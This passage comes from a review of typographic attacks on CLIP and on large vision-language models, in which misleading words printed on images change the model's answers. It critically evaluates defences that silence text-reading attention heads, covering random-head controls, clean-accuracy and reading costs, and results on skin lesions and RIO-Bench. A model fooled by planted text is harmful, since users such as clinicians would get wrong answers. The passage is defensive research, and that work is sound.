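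These images closely resemble the ones that guided the search, with the same classes and the same way of adding text. The photographs with notes better test whether the selected heads also carry text handwritten on paper. The gains there range from 9.4 to 31.1 points, and no model got worse on any of the three collections, so the selection has evidently not just adapted to a few computer fonts.

The individual figures are less reliable. Each photograph accounts for 0.6 points on Disentangling and 0.9 on PAINT, so ViT-G's gain of 9.4 points on Disentangling amounts to 17 photographs. Hufe and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The models also rank differently on these two small collections. ViT-B gains the most on Disentangling but ties with ViT-L for the smallest gain on PAINT, so the results provide little evidence about which size of model benefits most.

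Results differed widely between two specialised datasets with text printed on the photographs. Silencing heads raised accuracy by 20.2 to 28.7 points on photographs of food in 101 categories. On photographs of 100 aircraft variants, ViT-B gained only 5.9 points, reaching 16.2%. Silencing heads can only recover answers that the model could have given without the text, and ViT-B identifies about 28% of the aircraft variants correctly when no text is added.

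### A classifier for skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also studied skin lesion diagnosis, where errors are more serious than in most uses of CLIP. They took WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L that Yang and colleagues had adapted to photographs of skin lesions, and printed misleading diagnostic labels on the images. They reran the Dyslexify search with ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 images that the model has to sort into benign and malignant, and tested the resulting model on four datasets.

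| Dataset | Original images | With text | With text, heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

On the Melanoma set, silencing the heads recovered 19.3 of the 22.0 points lost to the text, the best result of the four datasets. On HAM10k it recovered less than a third of the loss. BCN20k and HAM10k have seven or eight possible diagnoses, and the original model classifies only about a third of their images correctly, so the practical value of protecting it there is doubtful. The datasets also aren't independent, because ISIC2019 draws on the same image collections as BCN20k and HAM10k and was the source of the images used to choose the heads.

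The experiment shows that a specialised medical model can inherit CLIP's weakness and that the same remedy helps. It doesn't measure how often misleading text appears in real clinical photographs, because Hufe and colleagues added all of it themselves. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error in the benign-or-malignant task equally, although missing a melanoma is usually much worse than a false alarm.

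### Gains with attribution scores

Liu and colleagues chose heads by what the heads pass on instead of where they attend, and tested the result on the same five sizes of CLIP. They used the three collections of photographs and added a more varied set of their own. To make it, they had an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, place the name of a wrong class next to the object in 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The word might appear as a neon sign, speech balloon, street sign or engraved metal plate. The edits changed 16.3% of an image's pixels on average, and the model occasionally misspelled the word.

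In their concept-localization paper, Liu and colleagues score heads along random directions. They report the share of images that the model labels as the object and the share that it labels as the printed word.

| Model | RTA-100: object | RTA-100: printed word | Edited images: object | Edited images: printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3% → 68.7% | 30.8% → 12.6% | 54.6% → 74.2% | 33.0% → 7.1% |
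| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% → 68.9% | 39.0% → 21.2% | 58.2% → 74.9% | 32.9% → 12.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% → 76.2% | 42.0% → 14.4% | 56.6% → 79.1% | 36.9% → 9.5% |
| ViT-g/14 | 50.3% → 68.8% | 45.8% → 23.4% | 57.0% → 76.4% | 36.4% → 12.7% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0% → 75.7% | 32.5% → 15.3% | 62.3% → 80.6% | 31.0% → 8.9% |

In every row, the share of answers naming the printed word fell by more than the share naming the object rose. For ViT-B/16 on the edited images, for example, the printed word's share fell 25.9 points and the object's rose 19.6. The other 6.3 points went to labels that were neither. Some of these images may be hard to recognise. The silenced heads may also have carried some information about objects, as the overlap with border-attending heads in ViT-B/16 would suggest.

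The defence uses random directions, but its results hardly depend on which ones are drawn. Liu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with four random seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.4 points for every model on RTA-100 and the edited images, and it reached 3.7 points on the two smaller collections.

The largest gain in either paper comes from the label-free suppression paper. When Liu and colleagues suppressed the heads chosen by the Clarity Score, the accuracy of ViT-H/14 on the Disentangling photographs rose from 39.4% to 86.2%, a gain of 46.9 points (95% confidence interval: 39.4 to 54.4 points). They calculated the interval by drawing 10,000 new test sets of the same size at random from the existing images, allowing repeats, and recalculating the gain on each. The interval therefore reflects chance in which photographs happened to be in the collection, but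 not how the gain might differ with other kinds of text or another choice of heads.

The figure may be less certain than even that interval indicates. Both papers give the size of the Disentangling collection as 171 images, but the percentages in the concept-localization paper fit a total of 180, and those in the label-free suppression paper fit 160. The unprotected ViT-H/14 scores 46.1% in the first paper and 39.4% in the second. The best gain on this collection in the concept-localization paper, which has the higher starting score, is 36.1 points. The maximum gain of 46.9 points therefore depends partly on which version of a small test set Liu and colleagues used.

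The results are steadier on the larger test sets. Silencing the heads chosen by the Clarity Score raised the five models' scores by between 9.7 and 21.8 points on RTA-100 and between 12.8 and 23.3 points on the edited images. ViT-H/14 gained 21.8 points on RTA-100, with an interval from 19.0 to 24.6. On PAINT's 110 photographs, ViT-L/14 gained 6.4 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 15.5. This was the only gain among the 20 combinations of model and attacked test set that was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

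Training sparse dictionaries did not visibly improve protection. Averaged over the five models, silencing heads chosen by text attribution with dictionaries gave 70.8% on RTA-100 and 76.7% on the edited images. Using random directions instead of dictionaries, which requires no training, gave 71.7% and 77.0%.

It is less clear whether attribution selects better heads than attention does. In the concept-localization paper, Liu and colleagues reran Dyslexify on the same images they used for their own method, 0.1% of the ImageNet training set. Their method averaged 75.5% over all models and attacked test sets, and Dyslexify averaged 69.4%. Hufe and colleagues had used far more data for Dyslexify, and the lead shrinks to 4.6 points against their published figures on the three test sets that both groups used. On ViT-L, Dyslexify's published figures are higher than those for Liu and colleagues'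 method on two of the three, including 76.4% against 68.9% on PAINT.

The results of the Dyslexify reruns also differ. Liu and colleagues report 67.0% for ViT-g/14 on RTA-100 in one paper and 59.9% in the other, a difference larger than the average lead of their own method. On balance the results favour attribution, most clearly on ViT-H/14, but the two methods also search different layers and suppress the heads in different ways, so the score may not be the reason.

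### Would randomly chosen heads work as well?

Silencing heads could help under attack even if the scores failed to identify the text-reading heads. Recognizing text might be easier to disrupt than recognizing objects, so any damage to the late layers would make the model less sensitive to words. A random-head control tests this by silencing the same number of heads, chosen without regard to their scores.

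Dyslexify needs such a control more than most methods, because its search keeps a head only if silencing it raises accuracy on attacked images. The same search would presumably find some heads worth silencing even from a shuffled list. The final gain is therefore evidence that silencing some set of heads helps, but not that the Typographic Attention Score was needed to find that set. Hufe and colleagues don't report a search from a shuffled list.

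Liu and colleagues compared the Clarity Score, which chooses heads without using accuracy under attack, with random selection. For each of the five models, they drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each as large as the set chosen by the score. They suppressed each set in the same way and measured the change in accuracy on the edited images. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

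| Model | Mean of 20 random sets | Worst random set | Best random set | Heads chosen by Clarity Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −5.1 | −35.9 | +11.8 | +18.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | −0.8 | −45.3 | +11.7 | +14.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | +7.9 | −14.1 | +16.5 | +23.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +4.8 | −19.5 | +16.4 | +18.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | −3.7 | −45.6 | +12.6 | +12.8 |

On all five models, silencing the heads chosen by the Clarity Score gave higher accuracy than silencing any of the 20 random sets. If the score were no better than a random draw, its set would rank first out of 21 about 5% of the time on any one model. Ranking first on all five would be extremely unlikely, even though the models share training data and may behave alike. Silencing random sets lowered accuracy on average on three of the five models, so general damage to the late layers can't explain the gains.

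Silencing the heads chosen by the Clarity Score beat silencing the best random set by 6.8 points on ViT-B/16 and ViT-H/14, but by only 0.2 points, or about ten of the 5,000 images, on ViT-bigG/14. The confidence interval for the chosen heads in that model runs from 11.6 to 14.1 points, so their result is indistinguishable from that of the best random set. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the chosen heads beat the random sets' average by 16.5 points and that the random sets did much more harm on clean images. Silencing heads chosen by text attribution gained 18.0 points on the same model, but the random sets matched the size of the Clarity Score's selection, so the comparison isn't exact.

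Silencing random sets of heads sometimes helped a lot, and on ViT-H/14 it raised accuracy by 7.9 points on average. This is still compatible with the idea that particular heads read text, because the sets were all drawn from the last fifth of the layers, where text-reading heads are common, and a random set would often include a few. The control therefore tests the choice of heads within the late layers, but not whether late layers are the right place to look.

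In the worst draws, silencing a set of the same size lowers a model's accuracy by more than 45 points, which means that certain late heads, or combinations of them, are essential for recognising objects. Together with the gains from silencing the chosen heads, this is good evidence that late heads have different functions and that the scores capture some of these differences.

On ViT-H/14, more than half of the accuracy gain on RTA-100 came from four heads. Suppressing the four with the most extreme text attribution raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%, and suppressing 15 heads raised it to 76.3%.

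*Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* reports a similar contrast with smaller components and a different measure. The study used stimuli from cognitive neuroscience to find units in vision-language models that respond selectively to written words. Removing those units impaired reading but left general visual and language comprehension intact, while removing random units did not have this effect.

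Text may also reach the answer by routes other than the selected heads. After the intervention in the concept-localization paper, ViT-L/14 still labeled 31.1% of the Disentangling photographs with the printed word, down from 47.8%. Some of the remaining errors may come from heads in earlier layers, which Liu and colleagues didn't search, or from late heads that fell just short of the threshold.

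## What does it cost on clean images and in reading ability?

Silencing text-reading heads makes CLIP slightly worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs, but much worse at reading. Accuracy on these photographs usually falls by less than one percentage point. Dyslexify lowers CLIP's score on a word-recognition test by up to 30 points.

### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

All five Dyslexify models stayed within one point of their original accuracy on ImageNet-100. ViT-G lost the most, at 0.66 points, and ViT-B gained 0.64. But Hufe and colleagues used ImageNet-100 to choose the heads and ended the search before the loss reached one point, so a much larger loss on other photographs of the same 100 classes was unlikely.

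Food-101 and Aircraft, which contain photographs of food and aircraft, are a better test because the search didn't use them. ViT-L's accuracy fell by 1.17 points on Food-101, from 90.5% to 89.3%, and by 1.74 points on Aircraft, from 36.4% to 34.6%. The other four models lost less than a point on either dataset. These small drops mean that ViT-L makes about 12% more errors on Food-101 and has lost nearly 5% of its correct answers on Aircraft. CLIP may have been using genuine text in some of the pictures, such as an airline's name on a fuselage. The search also selected a larger share of heads in ViT-L than in any other model.

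Silencing heads sometimes raises accuracy on clean images. The skin-lesion model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on the original HAM10k images and changed by half a percentage point or less on the other three medical datasets. HAM10k has about 10,000 images, so the gain is unlikely to be chance, but Hufe and colleagues don't explain it. The model chooses among seven diagnoses and gets most of these images wrong, so it may simply be giving a common diagnosis more often.

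In the label-free suppression paper, Liu and colleagues choose heads without using clean accuracy, so ImageNet-100 is a fairer test of their method. It is also the only clean dataset on which they test CLIP. The table shows the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for the heads chosen by each of their scores and for the same 20 random sets of late heads used in the test under attack.

| Model | Clarity Score | Text attribution | Random sets: mean | Random sets: worst | Random sets: best |
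|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −11.6 | −62.1 | +0.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −8.2 | −55.5 | −0.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −4.3 | −23.3 | −1.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −24.0 | +0.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | −3.3 | −0.7 | −8.9 | −54.3 | −0.6 |

The largest loss on clean images from pruning chosen heads is 3.3 points (95% confidence interval: 2.6 to 4.0), for the Clarity Score on ViT-bigG/14. The paper's main text gives 2.9 points for the same model, which matches a separate evaluation on half of the clean images. The abstract gives a loss of up to 1%, which is true of the average over the five models but not of ViT-bigG/14. Pruning the Clarity Score's heads also protected this model only slightly more than pruning the best random set, so those heads probably include some that matter for recognising objects. Pruning the heads chosen by text attribution led to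 a smaller loss on clean images and more protection on the edited ones.

Pruning random sets of heads did far more damage on average than pruning the heads chosen by the Clarity Score, and ViT-B/16 lost 62.1 points with the worst random set. But on three of the five models, the least harmful random set did less damage than the Clarity Score's heads. A random set can be harmless just because it misses every important head, so a small loss on clean images is not by itself evidence that a method has found the text-reading heads.

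### What other late heads carry

Work on the concepts that late heads represent helps explain why some of them matter so much for clean accuracy. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) examined the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models. They used an existing algorithm to find five phrases that describe each head's output. ChatGPT then named the concept that the phrases had in common, and three language models judged whether each phrase fitted it. A head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of its five phrases that all three models accepted.

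Zeroing the ten heads with a score of 5 in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 76.4% on Food-101 and from 49.9% to 25.5% on ImageNet-A, an out-of-domain test set. Zeroing the same number of other heads at random did much less harm on the three datasets where Madasu and colleagues made that comparison. ViT-L/14 was less affected, losing only 2.3 points on Food-101. Dyslexify silenced eight heads in its ViT-B, which lowered Food-101 accuracy by 1.0 point, so its search evidently avoided most of the heads that carry concepts about food.

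The division between text and objects isn't perfect, though. Madasu and colleagues describe a head labelled "Letters" for which three of the five phrases describe photographs of the letters J, K and C, but the other two are "A swirling eddy" and "awe-inspiring sky". Silencing that head might also remove some information about skies. The evidence is slight because the phrases only approximate what a head represents, and a swirling eddy may just resemble the curves of a letter.

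The heads with a score of 5 also contribute to social bias. Madasu and colleagues had CLIP rank photographs of faces for 104 occupations and measured how unevenly racial and gender groups appeared near the top. Zeroing these heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 reduced the race measure from 64.6 to 55.6. Madasu and colleagues describe the reduction as consistent across models, but the race measure rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, from 59.3 to 59.8. The published bias tables don't include a control in which random heads are zeroed. A damaged model might associate occupations less strongly with any kind of face, so part of the improvement could come from general damage.

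This evidence shows that a head with a single, clear concept can affect both useful recognition and bias, so testing only one would miss the effect on the other. Similarly, silencing text-reading heads and then testing only object recognition would miss any effect on reading. The evidence does not show that the heads Dyslexify silences have a second function.

### The loss in reading

Hufe and colleagues measured CLIP's reading ability with IIIT5K, a collection of images of words. CLIP picks the word that best matches each image from a list of candidates, as it does with object labels. The table shows accuracy with the shorter of two lists.

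| Model | Original | Heads silenced | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 55% |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 46% |
| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 19% |
| ViT-G | 65.1% | 51.4% | 21% |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 27% |

With the longer list, ViT-L fell from 35.8% to 15.3% and ViT-H from 35.0% to 26.4%. Across both lists and all five models, the loss ranged from 8.6 to 30.5 percentage points.

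Silencing more heads doesn't necessarily cause a larger loss in reading ability. ViT-B lost 30.5 points after Dyslexify silenced eight heads, while ViT-H lost 12.2 after it silenced 24. ViT-B's larger loss didn't bring more protection, since both models gained about 20 points on ImageNet-100 images with printed text. ViT-H may have lost less because it has more heads that can carry text, so the selected heads account for less of its reading.

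All five models can still read to some extent, which supports the idea that words also reach the class token by routes other than the selected heads.

Object benchmarks hide most of this loss because few of their images require reading. Let p be the share of photographs that a model gets right only because it reads the text, and q the share that it gets wrong only because the text misleads it. If silencing the heads removed all reading and did nothing else, accuracy would change by

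q − p

If p is 2% and q is 1.5%, clean accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, even though the model can no longer read at all. Capping the drop in clean accuracy at one point therefore hardly limits how much reading ability the model can lose. ViT-B's small gain on ImageNet-100 could mean that q was larger than p, since Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright tags in some of those photographs.

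They conclude that these models are unsuitable for applications that benefit from text recognition, and recommend them where manipulated text is a greater danger than losing the ability to read. Skin-lesion diagnosis seems a good candidate, because the answer should depend on the skin. Chest X-rays are less clear-cut, because they often carry an "R" marker, and a model that missed it might confuse the right side with the left.

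Other uses always depend on reading text. A system that sorts scanned documents or identifies products by their labels would lose the information it needs. A content filter would too, because it has to recognise abusive words as well as abusive pictures. A driving system that could recognise a road sign but not read it would be dangerous.

Nobody has published the corresponding figures for heads chosen by the Clarity Score or text attribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in the label-free suppression paper that suppressing these heads impairs legitimate reading, but they leave measuring the loss to future work.

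### Suppressing heads only when they fire

Gating is their answer to the clean cost. It suppresses a selected head only on images where φ, the length of the vector that the head adds to the class token, is unusually large. In terms of the head's attention weights and value vectors, this firing statistic is

φ = |(Σⱼ Aⱼ vⱼ) W|

where W is the head's part of the output matrix. Computing it takes very little extra time, since the model works out most of these quantities anyway.

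To calibrate the gate, Liu and colleagues record each head's mean μ and standard deviation σ on half of the clean ImageNet-100 validation images. If μ is 4, σ is 1 and the threshold θ is 1, the gate suppresses the head whenever φ exceeds 5. The head might therefore stay active for an image without text, where φ is 4.2, and be suppressed when a misleading word raises φ to 7. Hufe and colleagues found watermarks in ImageNet-100, although Liu and colleagues describe the calibration images as free of text. The watermarks probably raise μ and σ a little and make the gate slightly less sensitive.

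The paper tests seven thresholds from 0.25 to 3 and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on half of the edited images with misleading text. This favours low thresholds, because clean accuracy plays no part in the choice. The chosen threshold was 0.25 in four of the ten combinations of model and score. If φ followed a normal distribution, a head would exceed that threshold on about 40% of clean images, so the gate would hardly be selective. At 1.5, the highest threshold chosen, it would do so on about 7%. The actual distribution may be quite different, but the paper's claim that clean images rarely trigger the gate needs to be checked by counting how often they do, at least for the low thresholds.

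The next table gives accuracy averaged over the five CLIP models.

| Heads chosen by | Suppressed | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Clarity Score | Always | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity Score | When firing | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
| Text attribution | Always | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
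| Text attribution | When firing | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

Gating with the Clarity Score reduces the average accuracy loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points. But it lowers accuracy on the Disentangling photographs from 82.4% to 76.8%, which keeps about 85% of the gain from constant suppression. Accuracy falls least on the edited images, but half of those images were used to choose the threshold.

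Almost two thirds of the average improvement on clean images comes from ViT-bigG/14, where gating cuts the accuracy loss from 3.3 to 0.4 points. Gating there makes up for a poor choice of heads. Always suppressing the heads chosen by text attribution lowers that model's clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, and it gives higher accuracy than the gated Clarity Score on RTA-100, PAINT and the edited images. With text attribution, gating seems hardly worthwhile, because it raises clean accuracy by about 0.1 points on average but lowers accuracy under attack by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

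Gating is unlikely to help much when an image contains useful text, because the selected heads respond to any text. A real "Stop" sign should trigger the gate about as readily as a misleading note. An IIIT5K image shows a word and little else, so the gate would probably suppress most of these heads.

 

Some useful words would still get through, because the gate misses some text. The drop from 82.4% to 76.8% on the Disentangling photographs indicates that it misses some misleading words too. Raising the threshold would let more useful and misleading words through. Gating therefore mainly reduces the accuracy loss on images without text, which was already small.

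Liu and colleagues also tried a finer version that searches individual patches for text, using one average direction per head. This did not restore accuracy under attack, apparently because many latents in these heads respond to particular words and averaging them blurs the signal. Separate probes for each latent located the text much better. A method that located text perfectly would still have to determine whether the text was useful.

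An operator who knows the task can make that decision instead. Silencing heads is easy to undo, so the same CLIP model could run with its text-reading heads off when it classifies objects and on when it reads labels. This works as long as no single task requires both classifying objects and reading text.

### Choosing when to read

Many tasks require a model to both recognise objects and read text. Waseda and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle, which has to recognise pedestrians and read traffic signs. They argue that researchers have tested defences almost entirely on object recognition, and that this rewards models for ignoring text. A good model would read or ignore the words in an image depending on the question.

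RIO-Bench tests this by asking about an object and about text in the same photograph, with and without misleading words. Waseda and colleagues built it from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and added questions about objects using labels that the Open Images dataset already had for those photographs. If the two kinds of questions used different photographs, a model might do worse on the text questions just because their photographs were harder. The validation set has 3,166 photographs.

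For an object question, the misleading word names an object that isn't in the picture. For a text question, the language model Llama-3 writes a short phrase that contradicts the right answer, such as "Go" where the answer is "Stop". The added phrase never covers the original text, so a person could still answer. Text questions are especially hard for a defence that silences heads, because the model has to read one word and disregard another, and switching a head that carries both words on or off can't separate them.

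Waseda and colleagues then fine-tuned several LVLMs on attacked images. They trained one version only on questions about objects and another on a balanced mixture of object and text questions. They also used the mixture to train only the vision encoder or only the language model. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with multiple-choice questions about objects and open-ended questions about text.

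| Training | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Object questions only | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Both kinds of question | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Both, vision encoder only | 90.8% | 83.8% | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| Both, language model only | 97.2% | 97.8% | 50.5% | 50.0% |

The model trained only on objects improved on object questions, even on clean images, but its accuracy on clean text questions fell by 19.2 points. Across the six LVLMs in the study, this loss ranged from 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 39.2 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. In one example, the LLaVA model had to read "iMac" in a picture with the added word "dell". It attended to both words but answered "computer monitor", as if the question had been about the object.

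Training on both kinds of question avoided the loss, so robustness and reading are compatible in principle. But the near-perfect scores on attacked objects may overstate robustness. Both of these models did slightly better on attacked images than on clean ones, perhaps because the added word in the multiple-choice questions is always one of the wrong options. A model could learn to rule out whichever option is printed in the image, and it would then fail on a jar with a correct label.

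Training only the language model worked almost as well as training both parts, while training only the vision encoder did not. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training the encoder lowered accuracy on attacked objects from 65.9% to 62.3%. Waseda and colleagues infer that the language model largely determines whether text is read or ignored, and that suppressing text in the encoder is the wrong approach for models that have to read. The experiment covers only two models and one training recipe, and the Qwen model's text scores didn't change, so the encoder training may have had little effect there. But the models' design supports the inference. The encoder usually processes the image without access to the question, and the language model can't use a word that the encoder has discarded.

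A CLIP classifier has no language model to make this choice. Silencing text-reading heads is therefore easier to justify in a CLIP classifier with a fixed set of object labels than in an LVLM that has to answer whatever users ask.

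## Does it still work in models that answer questions about images?

Silencing text-reading heads helps large vision-language models (LVLMs) much less than it helps CLIP. In their two papers, Liu and colleagues tested eight LVLMs on images with misleading text. The Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models gained between one and two percentage points on average, and the InternVL3.5 models gained almost nothing. In the only LVLM with a random-head control, silencing randomly chosen heads worked about as well on two of the three test sets with misleading text.

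### Text can bypass the class token

Dyslexify prevents text in an image from reaching the class token but not the patch tokens, so in an LVLM the text can still reach the language model through the patch tokens. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving LLaVA as an example, and call for more research on whether Dyslexify carries over to such models.

The obvious extension is to zero the selected heads' output for every patch token as well. That blocks more of the text, but probably not all of it. Leaving aside normalisation, the vector that the encoder produces for a patch is a sum:

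final patch token = initial patch token + Σ head outputs + Σ feed-forward outputs

Silencing a few heads removes a few terms from the first sum. The initial token and the outputs of all the other heads stay in it. If the patch shows part of the "G" in "Goose", the initial token already contains information about the letter's strokes. The silenced heads may have helped combine letters into a word or spread information about the word to other patches, but the language model can attend to the patches with the letters and work out the word itself.

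### Adapting the method

In CLIP, the text attribution score measures what a head sends to the class token. Many LVLMs don't have a class token, so in the concept-localization paper Liu and colleagues use the first visual token, the one for the top left corner of the image. They argue that vision transformers often store information about the whole image in redundant patch tokens, and that the first token is likely to be one of these. They don't test this assumption, and if it is wrong for some model, the score ranks that model's heads by what they send to one corner of the image.

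In the label-free suppression paper, Liu and colleagues train new sparse dictionaries on each LVLM's own vision encoder, so the method doesn't depend on heads found in CLIP. They score the heads on RIO-Bench images with text added to them. They report the stability of the selection separately for each test set, which suggests that they chose new heads for each one. The scores don't use the answers to the questions, but they do use the kind of image on which the method is tested.

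Both papers then replace the selected heads' output with zeros and ask the model RIO-Bench's multiple-choice questions about objects. There are 3,166 questions for clean images and 3,166 for each of three attack levels (easy, medium and hard), so one percentage point in each set is about 32 answers. Neither paper reports results for RIO-Bench's questions about text, which would show how much reading ability an LVLM loses.

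### Gains of one or two points

The next table gives the results from the concept-localization paper, before and after silencing the heads.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 68.3% → 69.7% | 65.7% → 66.5% | 54.9% → 55.5% | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 74.2% → 75.8% | 71.2% → 73.3% | 64.9% → 65.9% | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B | 67.3% → 69.1% | 66.7% → 66.9% | 60.9% → 62.4% | +1.1 |
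| InternVL3.5 8B | 63.9% → 64.0% | 60.8% → 61.2% | 50.1% → 50.3% | +0.2 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 57.0% → 57.0% | 55.7% → 55.4% | 46.6% → 46.9% | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0% → 49.7% | 46.5% → 48.0% | 38.6% → 40.5% | +1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49.9% → 52.3% | 48.7% → 49.8% | 46.1% → 47.2% | +1.5 |

The largest gain was 2.4 points, for Gemma 3 12B on the easy questions. That model answered 94.6% of the questions correctly on clean images, so the easy attack lowered its accuracy by about 45 points, and silencing the heads recovered roughly 5% of the loss. Dyslexify recovered 73% of the loss for the smallest CLIP model on ImageNet-100. Silencing heads barely changed accuracy on clean images (−0.3 to +0.6 points across the models).

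The abstract of the concept-localization paper calls these gains "substantial". In the later label-free suppression paper, Liu and colleagues describe "modest margins" and do not claim that their method picks better heads than chance in LVLMs. The gains hardly changed between the two papers. In the later paper's main comparison, the average scores of the two Gemma models and two of the Qwen models rose by 1.6 to 1.9 points, while those of the three InternVL models changed by between −0.1 and +0.1. The later paper added a repeat of the evaluation on three of the models, a random-head control and significance tests.

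Repeating the experiment is enough to weaken the result for Gemma 3 12B. On the easy questions, accuracy without any defence rose from 49.9% to 50.7%, while accuracy with the heads silenced fell from 52.3% to 51.7%, so the gain shrank from 2.4 points to 1.0. On the hard questions, it shrank from 1.4 points to about a quarter of a point. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to run-to-run noise of up to 0.8 points. The gain can change by more than that when the two accuracies move in opposite directions, as they did here. A one-point improvement in a single run is therefore weak evidence that silencing the heads helps this model.

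Qwen3-VL 8B held up better in the repeat. It gained 2.1, 2.0 and 1.7 points on the easy, medium and hard questions, and its average gain was at least as large as before.

### Do the chosen heads matter?

The control for Gemma 3 12B silences the same number of randomly chosen heads in each of the same layers. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 3,166, including results for gating ("when firing").

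| Model | Heads silenced | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 3,000 | 1,605 | 1,539 | 1,477 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Chosen, always | 2,996 | 1,636 | 1,572 | 1,485 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Chosen, when firing | 2,998 | 1,653 | 1,577 | 1,495 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Random, always | 2,986 | 1,641 | 1,571 | 1,457 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | None | 3,010 | 2,349 | 2,255 | 2,055 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Chosen, always | 3,011 | 2,416 | 2,319 | 2,109 |
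| Qwen3-VL 8B | Chosen, when firing | 3,010 | 2,406 | 2,306 | 2,090 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | None | 3,019 | 2,022 | 1,924 | 1,586 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Chosen, always | 3,017 | 2,019 | 1,925 | 1,584 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Chosen, when firing | 3,020 | 2,023 | 1,923 | 1,586 |

Silencing the random heads gave five more correct answers than silencing the chosen heads on the easy questions, and one fewer on the medium questions. Gemma's gains on these questions therefore don't seem to depend on finding the heads that read text. The random set may have included some text-reading heads, which could also explain why silencing random sets helped CLIP. Or silencing almost any heads in these layers may blur small details such as letters more than whole objects.

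On the hard questions, Gemma gave eight more correct answers than before when the chosen heads were silenced and 20 fewer when the random heads were silenced. Most of the 28-answer gap therefore comes from the harm done by silencing random heads. Gemma gave the printed word as its answer to 52.7% of the hard questions without any intervention. That share rose slightly to 53.2% with the random heads silenced and fell slightly to 52.4% with the chosen heads silenced. The score may therefore be better at avoiding heads that Gemma needs than at finding heads whose removal protects it. The results on clean images fit this, since Gemma lost 14 correct answers when the random heads were silenced and four when the chosen heads were.

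Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the difference from the random heads on the hard questions. But they tested three sets of attacked questions, and if the tests were independent, at least one p-value this low would occur by chance about 9% of the time. They also drew only one random set of heads for Gemma. The effects of random sets varied widely in CLIP, so a second set might give quite different results.

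A random-head control can give a much clearer result when a model depends on the selected heads. *From Retrieval to Recognition* silenced OCR heads, which read text for the language model, in three models specialised for transcribing documents, choosing the heads on one part of the data and testing them on another. In the GLM-OCR model, silencing the heads for tables lowered a table transcription score by 0.903, compared with 0.032 for random heads from the same layers. For formulas, the drops were 0.846 and 0.016. The sizes of these effects aren't comparable with those in Gemma, because these models have a narrower task and the test measures lost reading ability instead of resistance to misleading text.

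Qwen3-VL 8B shows the clearest gains from silencing the chosen heads, but Liu and colleagues didn't silence random heads in it for comparison. This is the most important missing control, because without it we don't know whether silencing other heads in the same layers would help as much.

### Silencing the heads only when they fire

To use gating in LVLMs, Liu and colleagues measure a head's activity by the average length of the vector it adds to each token, not just to the class token. They record each head's normal activity on 500 ImageNet images without text. They choose the threshold on half of the easy questions, which may slightly inflate the results for that set. The best threshold was 0.25 standard deviations above normal activity in all three models.

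On Gemma 3 12B, gating produced 104 more correct answers than no intervention across the three attacked sets, compared with 72 for constant suppression. Gating also reduced the loss on clean images from four answers to two. The difference between gating and constant suppression could be due to chance (p = 0.20), and Liu and colleagues conclude only that gating matches constant suppression on this model.

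On Qwen3-VL 8B, constant suppression works better than gating. It added 185 correct answers on the attacked images, compared with 143 for gating, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Constant suppression also did not reduce performance on clean images, so there was no loss for gating to fix. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving the heads off all the time in this model.

These p-values come from McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one version of the model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the intervention made no difference, about half of these changes should be improvements. For constant suppression on Gemma's easy questions, the net gain of 31 answers has a p-value of 0.06. This implies that roughly 250 answers changed, about 140 from wrong to right and 110 from right to wrong. Silencing the heads therefore changes many more of Gemma's answers than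 the 31 in the net gain.

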